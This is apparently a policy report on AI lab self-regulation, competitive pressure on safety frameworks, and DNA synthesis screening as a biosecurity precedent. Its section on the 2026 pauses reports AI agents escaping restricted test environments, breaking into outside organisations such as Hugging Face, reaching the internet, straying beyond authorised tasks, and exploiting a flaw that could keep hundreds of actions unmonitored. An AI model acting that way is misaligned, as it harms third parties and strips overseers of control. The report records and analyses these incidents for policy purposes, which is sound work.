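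The last promise is weaker than the others because, as CNA reports, companies will only aim to hold the board meeting, so one that missed the date could still claim to have kept its word. The order is also awkward, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards it would presumably audit against. It could spend January learning how the company works, but it might also end up helping to write the standards it will later apply.

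The wording on biology also changed between September and December, when it stopped covering capabilities, which are what biological tests measure. In the December statement, quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, the technical controls will monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity" to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. A model can be aligned in this sense and still give a patient user good advice about a pathogen.

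This may be loose drafting. The original accord still stands, and a company that wants to monitor biological capabilities has good reason to continue. But a company could meet the December timetable with a plan for stopping rogue software agents, which had caused several public incidents that year, while doing almost nothing new about biological misuse.

### Public yardsticks or an appearance of control?

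Governments like pledges partly because they are quick. The White House went from a one-page accord to a set of dates in about two months. Most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of three federal bills on frontier AI, would take 18 months to come into effect, and Congress has yet to pass it. A pledge, like a company's written framework, also gives critics a standard to judge the company by. Without Google's pledge, the British parliamentarians could not have accused it of breaking a promise.

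Critics have argued since the first AI summit, held at Bletchley in 2023, that voluntary commitments are not enough. After the summit, a group of participants called in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2024), for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

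The accord's reception supports this worry. On the day he signed it, Trump said it "really is a form of protection". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that it should give people more confidence that each lab's technology would work as intended. At that point no company had hired an auditor under the accord, and the minimum standards did not exist. Anyone who believed either statement would have thought the public safer than it was.

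A more serious criticism is that pledges take the place of laws. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and legislators who believe that companies are handling the problem have less reason to act. So far the accord has not stopped members of Congress from proposing laws. They introduced two of the three bills in the week the White House announced its dates. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn their steps into law. None of the bills has passed, so it is too early to know whether the accord will become a basis for legislation or an excuse to avoid it.

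So far, pledges have worked best when they required something visible by a set date. The Seoul deadline led many labs to publish safety frameworks, and everyone could see who had missed it. Pledges have worked badly for duties that recur with every model and that outsiders cannot observe. Most of the work that protects the public from biological misuse falls into this category, including testing models before release, interpreting the results and building filters that withstand persistent users.

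Companies tend to keep promises like the accord's dated items, so most of the six will probably be able to name an auditor by the new year. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditors look at biology at all, and what they find, because the accord sends their reports to a board committee and does not require anybody to publish them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it and what they changed as a result. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. The White House could ask for such a report, including a page on biological capabilities, without a new law.

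## What competition does to rules a company can rewrite

A company can weaken a safety rule it wrote itself, and competition gives it a reason to. Critics of self-regulation argue that a lab that pays for strong safeguards will lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, so even managers who believe in a rule will eventually relax it. A simple game-theory model shows how this argument works and what it assumes.

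### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies each have a costly safety rule and must decide whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative and represent everything the companies care about, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival keeps its rule | Rival drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its rule | 3 each | Company 1, rival 4 |
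| Company drops its rule | Company 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

Two rival companies might each choose whether to keep a safety rule. If the rival keeps its rule, a company gets 4 points for dropping its own and 3 for keeping it. If the rival drops its rule, the company gets 2 for dropping and 1 for keeping. Each company does better by dropping its rule whatever its rival does, so both drop their rules and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or dishonest.

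A penalty of more than 1 point for dropping the rule changes the outcome, because keeping the rule is then better whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5 points, for example, a company that drops the rule gets 2.5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps the rule, and 0.5 instead of 1 if its rival drops it too. If a company expects to escape punishment three times out of four, the penalty has to be above 4 to have the same effect.

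Companies also face this choice with every new model, which may help. Suppose each keeps its rule as long as the other does, and drops it for good after the other's first breach. A company that drops its rule gains one point now but loses one in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each round half as much as the one before, the later losses (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on) add up to one point, which cancels the gain. A company that values later rounds more than this would keep its rule without any regulator.

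But this works only if each company can see what the other does. A lab can read a rival's published policy, but it cannot easily tell whether the rival has weakened its biological filters. A third company that never had a rule would also make the threat less effective, because it would take customers from both.

The payoffs are open to dispute. Managers who fear a catastrophe might value being the only company without a rule at 2.5 instead of 4. They would then keep their rule as long as they trusted the rival to keep its own, and promises that each company could verify might be enough to create that trust.

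### What could serve as the penalty

Law is the most obvious candidate, because a legislature can make the penalty as large as it likes. But a law that only punishes companies for breaking their published policies would do little about this problem, because a company could revise its policy first and then act on the new version without breaking it.

Liability is less promising for biology. After an outbreak, the victims would have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, and investigators might never find out which one he used.

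In biology, customers may reward a company that drops its safety rule. A vaccine researcher will notice when a filter refuses a legitimate question, but customers are unlikely to notice that a filter on questions about pathogens is weak. Customers may leave a company over safety failures they do notice, such as a model deleting their files.

Employees know more than customers and are expensive to replace. They can object, leak or resign, but only if they learn about a change to the rules and think it matters. Concern for reputation also restrains a lab only if people are paying attention, and it seems to matter more to a lab that markets itself as the careful one. The labs' revisions to their rules give some idea of how strong these pressures are.

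### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework. Under this section, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

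OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim, both of which OpenAI says are meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

The argument for the clause has some force in biology. OpenAI's filters will not stop an attacker who can get the same help from an unprotected model, but they will still get in the way of vaccine researchers. This assumes that the unprotected model is just as capable and that attackers know about it. OpenAI's monitoring might also catch an attacker who uses its model instead.

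One weakness of the clause is that it ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. On an invented ten-point scale of protection, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 after a rival released a model at 2, and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk should rule out such a steep cut, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it reviews safeguards, but OpenAI does not have to say publicly how much weight the group gave that risk.

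Critics of the clause at the time included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause since. The clause is better evidence that OpenAI expected competition to strain its rules than that competition had already weakened them.

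### Anthropic's security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard. The earlier version had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders, including employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

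Anthropic explained in its change log that its biological threat model involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that works on nearly every question was more likely to cause this than theft, since few employees were in a position to steal the model. That is reasonable as an argument about probabilities, but a single thief who posted the files online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic could not recall those files, whereas it can repair a jailbreak.

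The timing makes the change look like an adjustment to meet a launch date. Anthropic had expected since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it might soon need ASL-3, so it could have revised the standard well before the release. But Anthropic didn't mention competitors in its stated reasons, and a company with no rivals might also have wanted to launch on schedule. Anthropic also chose to apply ASL-3 before it was sure the model required it.

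### The promise to pause

The clearest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy paired each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide steps on its own.

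Anthropic gives competition as a reason. Its policy describes a "collective action problem" in which a careful developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research, while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that cites "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

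Anthropic also gave reasons less related to rivals. It said its models' test results fell in a "zone of ambiguity", particularly in biology, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also said that American politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. On that last point, it cites a RAND report which found that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

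The last of these reasons convincingly explains why the old promise had become hard to keep. But the old policy already required Anthropic to pause if it could not build the safeguards. Anthropic was really saying that it no longer thought a pause by one company would make the world safer. That may be true, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and every lab can believe that it is the more careful one.

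In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic kept the existing protections for biology but lowered its own ambitions for the next level. It recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to the second-highest of RAND's five levels once models can help create new weapons, but its own plan for that threshold sets only ASL-3 as the minimum.

Anthropic says in an appendix, which it kept in version 3.4 in July, that it will still delay a model in two situations. In the first, it clearly leads in "highly capable" models and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, all its competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has fallen behind them. The second promise resembles the patient strategy in the repeated game, since Anthropic will keep up its safeguards if others do. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information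 to tell which situation it is in. Both promises also depend on the threshold for automated AI research, so crossing a biological threshold would not by itself trigger either.

The revision somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything. The damage was evidently too small, or too easy to foresee, to stop the change. It also fell partly on other labs, whose promises became less credible.

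Existing biological filters survived all three revisions. Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost. This fits the game well, because a company gains little by dropping a cheap rule, so a mild penalty is enough to make it keep the rule. Competition did more damage to Anthropic's promise to stop training, because keeping that promise could have meant losing its place among the leading labs.

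### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down while their rivals carried on, which no leading lab would do if competition were as strong as the game suggests.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and its work on the upcoming Astra model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and added monitoring that increases computing use by about 20%. If that increase applied to all of a lab's work, the lab would get about a sixth less done on the same computers.

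The old framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework again before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it set out stronger safeguards for the model. So OpenAI was still working out the rules for Critical models a few weeks before it had one.

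| Date | What the company did | Trigger | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training and work on Astra | The Hugging Face intrusion | After |
| August | Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Followed intrusions by its own models during tests | After |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | After the escape; OpenAI said it had contained it |
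| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authorised tasks | Before public release |
| 30 November | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models | No single incident, according to Amodei | Before release |

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It announced its August pause in a post at the end of that month.

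OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access during training and had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The two groups had not checked OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

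GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of caution before harm, since OpenAI held back the finished model because of its own tests. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision in a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as being in a "heated battle" with Anthropic. The delay did not obviously ruin OpenAI's business. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, and Bloomberg reports that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on one professional benchmark at a fraction of the cost, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

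OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic's pause at the end of that month departs further from the game's prediction, because the company acted alone, just after its main rival released a stronger model.

These cases show that a leading lab can slow down alone for days or weeks, and in one case for nearly two months. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a permanent disadvantage. A pause that prevents another break-in may also be in the lab's own interest, because the lab bears much of the harm when an agent escapes. Within days, an escape can damage its systems, bring in investigators and frighten business customers.

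A weak biological filter produces no such warning and may look fine until somebody misuses the model. Most of the harm would then fall on people outside the company. Concerns about biology triggered none of these pauses. The labs did act before any known harm when they added biological safeguards in 2025, but those precautions were affordable. No leading lab is yet publicly known to have given up a long commercial lead because of biological risk alone.

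### Slowing down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

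On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down. He worried that AI was accelerating AI research faster than safety work could keep up, and he cited the Hugging Face intrusion as proof that existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed steps beginning with placing outside evaluators in the labs and leading to coordination between companies and countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

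The signatories and chief executives see the pressure at work, so their statements are good evidence that it is real. They are weaker evidence that nobody can resist it, because a manager who says that no company can slow down alone is also explaining why his own has not, and because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra only about two weeks after Amodei's essay.

Joint restraint would also benefit the companies already ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media made this complaint about the American labs and pointed out that Amodei wanted to widen the American lead over China. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption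 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

This suspicion is hard to dismiss because two labs that agree to keep their safety rules go from 2 points each to 3 in the game, and two manufacturers that agree to raise prices can make the same gain at their customers' expense. To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, a court has to look at what the companies agreed to restrict and who benefits.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in California on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They say the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Their main evidence is the public replies to Amodei's essay, along with the July statement. They object to what they call a "shortcut" in which "collective restraint" replaces individual accountability, but not to a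 company slowing down on its own.

The legal risk is serious, although the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case because public agreement with an essay is not necessarily a binding deal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. A statute that protects some joint research and standard-setting would cover only part of such a plan. Good intentions may not help much either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to protect public safety, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

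A more useful comparison is the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. That agreement limited a public benefit. Labs that agreed on a minimum standard for biological filters, and left each other free to exceed it, would be doing nearly the opposite. An agreement on release dates would be much harder to defend, especially if it also kept prices up.

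Amodei recognised the problem. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs or at least enabled them, and that officials would not need to take part. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both can be right, because each lab can already strengthen its safeguards and accept outside evaluators on its own. The labs need legal protection mainly for an agreement in which each slows down because the others have promised to, which would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

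### The companies outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement among the leading American labs would leave out many developers, including several that publish their models' files. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. At that pace, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January might appear in a comparable open model by May. An attacker blocked by the closed model's filters could then download the open one.

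Open models may already have reached the lower biological threshold. Anthropic began treating its models as possibly useful to novices in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same in July. If open models were also about four months behind then, ones of similar general ability appeared between September and November that year. In that case, a lab's filter today would protect the public only from people who don't know about the open models or find them too difficult to run.

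But the inference from Epoch's estimate to biology is shaky, for several reasons:

- The four months describe general ability. An open model could be further behind in virology, or hardly behind at all.
- Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. This may widen the gap in biology, although the case of Evo 2 shows that others can put some of the knowledge back.
- Matching a closed model's test scores is not the same as helping somebody complete laboratory work. The 2025 trial with novices found no clear benefit even from the leading closed models.
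- A large open model still needs expensive computers and some skill to run, unless another company offers it as a service.

It is also unclear how a pause by the leaders would affect their lead over open-weight developers. If open-weight developers learn mainly from the leaders' products and methods, a pause would slow them too. If they progress independently, they would catch up, and the leaders would have to choose between resuming work and losing their influence over what attackers can use. Anthropic's "collective action problem" argument is most convincing in the second case.

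Four months can be useful if governments and companies know what they are preparing for. They could warn hospitals, or look for the stages of an attack that a new model makes easier. But four months is too short to develop a new vaccine. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country. Restraint by the leading labs therefore helps most when somebody uses the time to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker has, such as checks on who can buy synthetic DNA.

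## DNA synthesis screening, from voluntary checks towards legal duties

A biologist can send a company a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus could use the same service, so many sellers check what customers order and who they are. For most of the past two decades, they have done this under rules they wrote themselves. This makes DNA synthesis the closest biosecurity precedent for AI self-regulation. It is also more advanced than AI self-regulation, since the US government has begun to turn these voluntary checks into duties.

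### How a company checks an order

A provider of synthetic DNA compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because a vaccine researcher may need the same gene as an attacker. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff then look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. The provider may fill the order, refuse it, or refer it to the authorities if doubts remain. It also keeps records so that investigators can trace material back to the buyer.

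Private companies and researchers started DNA synthesis screening. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private groups developed screening software that sellers could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The need for screening became clearer in 2006, when a newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the purchase.

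### The consortium of 2009

In November 2009 five competitors, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed to screen every synthetic gene order under a common protocol that covered sequence checks, customer checks, records, refusing and reporting orders, and compliance with the law. Members compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens and supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, as *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* describes.

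The US government's first guidance for sellers, issued in 2010, was also voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization later published two standards that include basic requirements for screening. Much of the industry therefore adopted similar checks without a law requiring them. AI labs share nothing quite so specific, since each sets its own biological threshold and chooses its own tests.

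The consortium has grown from five companies to 36, including some that make benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its market share has barely changed. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) put the founders' share at 80%, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives about 80% for today's members. The two estimates may not cover the same products, but both leave about a fifth of the market outside the consortium. Some companies outside it may still follow its protocol, since anyone can.

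Market share also overstates the security that the scheme provides. Ordinary customers choose a seller for its price and speed, whereas an attacker would look for one that doesn't screen orders. A scheme that covers 80% of sales could therefore stop far fewer than 80% of attackers.

Checks on members have been light. A company had to show that it could screen before it joined, but the consortium required no later test, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, a research group that brings together industry, universities and government. A member could therefore let its system decline after joining. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* adds that gaps in official guidance and standards led companies to assess risks inconsistently.

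Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally requires turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the business. AI labs also complain of this free-rider problem, and in DNA synthesis the companies that pay for safeguards have asked for a law. Gammack has a commercial interest in a law because his rivals would have to bear a cost that Ansa already bears. His interest seems to match the public's on this point, although the two could differ over the details. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) names regulatory capture as a risk. Established sellers could, for example, press for rules that suit their own systems and burden small entrants.

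### What tests of the system found

Providers have done badly in outside tests. In 2024 researchers at MIT, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, reported that 36 of 38 providers had shipped genetic material from a dangerous virus when they should have questioned the order. The providers seem to have broken no law, since none required them to screen. Esvelt has a stake in the subject because he helped to found a free screening service, but such a high failure rate is hard to attribute to the testers' preferences.

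In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could design variants of dangerous proteins that DNA sellers' screening software missed, as the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* recounts. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Before publishing, it worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most of the variants. It restricted the sensitive details to vetted researchers. Screening software can therefore improve quickly after someone finds a weakness, if sellers install the update.

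*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security work, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to companies that screen, about 28% of all companies would still fail to catch a dangerous order (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

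For this reason Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which companies are weak. This secrecy makes sense for security, but it also protects careless companies from bad publicity, one of the few penalties in a voluntary scheme. Somebody with the power to act on the results therefore has to see them, even if the public cannot.

### The letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging American legislators to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Meta's chief AI officer, the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa, and an executive of ATUM (formerly DNA2.0) also signed. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, the organisers were the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think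 tank, and the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan one.

The signatories wanted synthesis providers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers, and providers to record what they sell. They asked Congress to act in the current session and suggested that states consider rules based on existing guidelines. In the text, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they call the evidence on AI and present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and say the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. This may explain why David Baker, who had defended AI protein design in 2024, signed alongside people who fear AI much more.

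An obvious objection is that AI companies were asking for binding rules on another industry, in a letter that contains no duty for AI developers. Two days earlier, Trump had signed the order under which AI developers could voluntarily submit their models for inspection. Semafor's short report on the letter also draws this contrast. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts it as an advantage of screening that the burden falls mainly on DNA sellers, with little on AI development. A sceptic could say this is why the labs found the letter so easy to sign. The labs may also gain from screening, because a reliable check on DNA orders would weaken the case for restricting their models.

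The objection is weaker than it looks. The DNA sellers who signed the June letter were asking for rules on themselves, and screening protects the public from attackers who use open-weight models, whom the labs' own filters cannot stop. Since then, some of the AI signatories have also sought binding rules for their own industry, as Amodei did in November. But the letter is not evidence that the labs would accept for themselves the compulsory checks and records under a national standard that they asked of DNA sellers.

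### The bill in Congress

The organisers hoped the letter would help a bill that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced on 29 January. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. It would work roughly like this:

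- Commerce would keep a list of dangerous sequences, with a fast procedure for additions.
- Providers would screen orders against the list and verify their customers.
- Auditors would check their work, and testers would place trial orders at random intervals.
- A provider that failed would have a grace period to put things right before losing its approved status.
- The Attorney General could sue violators for up to $500,000 if they were individuals and $750,000 if they were companies.

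A large company could afford $750,000, but losing approved status might hurt it more, because anyone who receives federal funds would have to buy elsewhere. To limit the burden on research, the bill would allow quicker reviews for established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years.

S. 3741 differs slightly from the letter. As introduced, it does not explicitly require record-keeping, although auditors could hardly check past orders without records. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed a different part of the bill, which gives the White House 90 days to assess American oversight of biological risks. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, see this assessment as a first step towards fixing a system that lacks clear accountability.

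The bill was still pending in mid-November, as was H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject introduced on 31 August. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. A weaker bill, H.R. 3029, passed the House in July and would have the government support technical standards for screening. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". A compulsory scheme has proved harder to pass than a voluntary one, even though the leading sellers, the AI labs and members of both parties favour compulsory screening.

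### The November 2026 rules

The executive branch has moved further than Congress. Under a 2024 framework, the Biden administration made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA from providers that screened orders. Providers only had to attest publicly that they complied. The requirements were to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to guidance from Rutgers University. But nine days after that date, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

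The replacement took 18 months, and until then it was unclear what applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had scrapped the framework, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected a stricter part of it to take effect on 13 October 2026. Companies would then have to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

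The White House published a new national policy on 5 November. It requires organisations and researchers that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the requirements for certification. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, up from three under the old framework.

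NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send suppliers test orders. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027.

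| Scheme | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Member companies | The consortium, on entry | None in law |
| Federal guidance, 2010 | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Federal framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Suppliers, by public statement | Funding depended on compliance |
| National policy, 2026 | Federally funded buyers | NIST | Loss of funding for up to five years; fraud law |
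| S. 3741, if passed | Everyone who sells to US customers | Commerce, through audits and random tests | Court orders and damages up to $750,000 |

Experts interviewed by *Science* mostly approved of the policy, with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of the journal's report. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some key terms vague. Both had signed the June letter. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was less enthusiastic. She pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and covers only new benchtop machines, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

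The policy's largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but one with only private customers has little reason to start screening. A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy protects the public from such an attacker mainly if suppliers also screen customers it does not cover. A future president could also rewrite the policy, as the current president rewrote the previous one.

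Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, which ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes as must-pass legislation. If the European Parliament and member states adopt it, EU screening duties could apply regardless of who funds the research, while American duties still depend on federal funding. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread abroad because foreign sellers will want access to American customers. The rules would have less effect on sellers that don't need those customers, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's providers are in China.

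### What carries over to AI models

The screening practice easiest to apply to AI is a common test run by an outside body. Under the November policy, NIST will test screening software and suppliers itself instead of relying on companies' own statements. EBRC's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025) had already backed a policy that encourages "verifiable" screening. NIST also houses CAISI, which already works with AI labs, and it could send hidden test requests to their biological filters in much the same way. This would measure whether a safeguard works, but not how much a model helps a novice, which is harder to determine.

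DNA sellers can also buy screening software from another company. Under the November policy, the verified screener reports suspicious orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a sales manager cannot hide one to protect a lucrative sale. AI labs mostly build and run their own filters and decide what to report. An outside firm could run or check some of these filters, but it would need access to private conversations, which reveal more than most DNA orders.

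The policy also shows that a government can put pressure on sellers through their customers. Frontier labs do not depend on research grants, but they sell to universities, agencies and contractors that depend on public money. The government could require those customers to use only models whose biological safeguards have passed a test. Such a rule would probably put less pressure on a lab than the policy puts on a DNA company, since sales to researchers are a much smaller part of a lab's business.

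Other features of DNA screening are poorly suited to AI. An order is a fixed string of letters that a company can check before shipping. A conversation with a model has no fixed content to check in advance, and no government keeps a list of forbidden answers to compare it with. The difference is narrowing, however, as screeners start to assess what a sequence does, which takes more judgement than matching it to a list.

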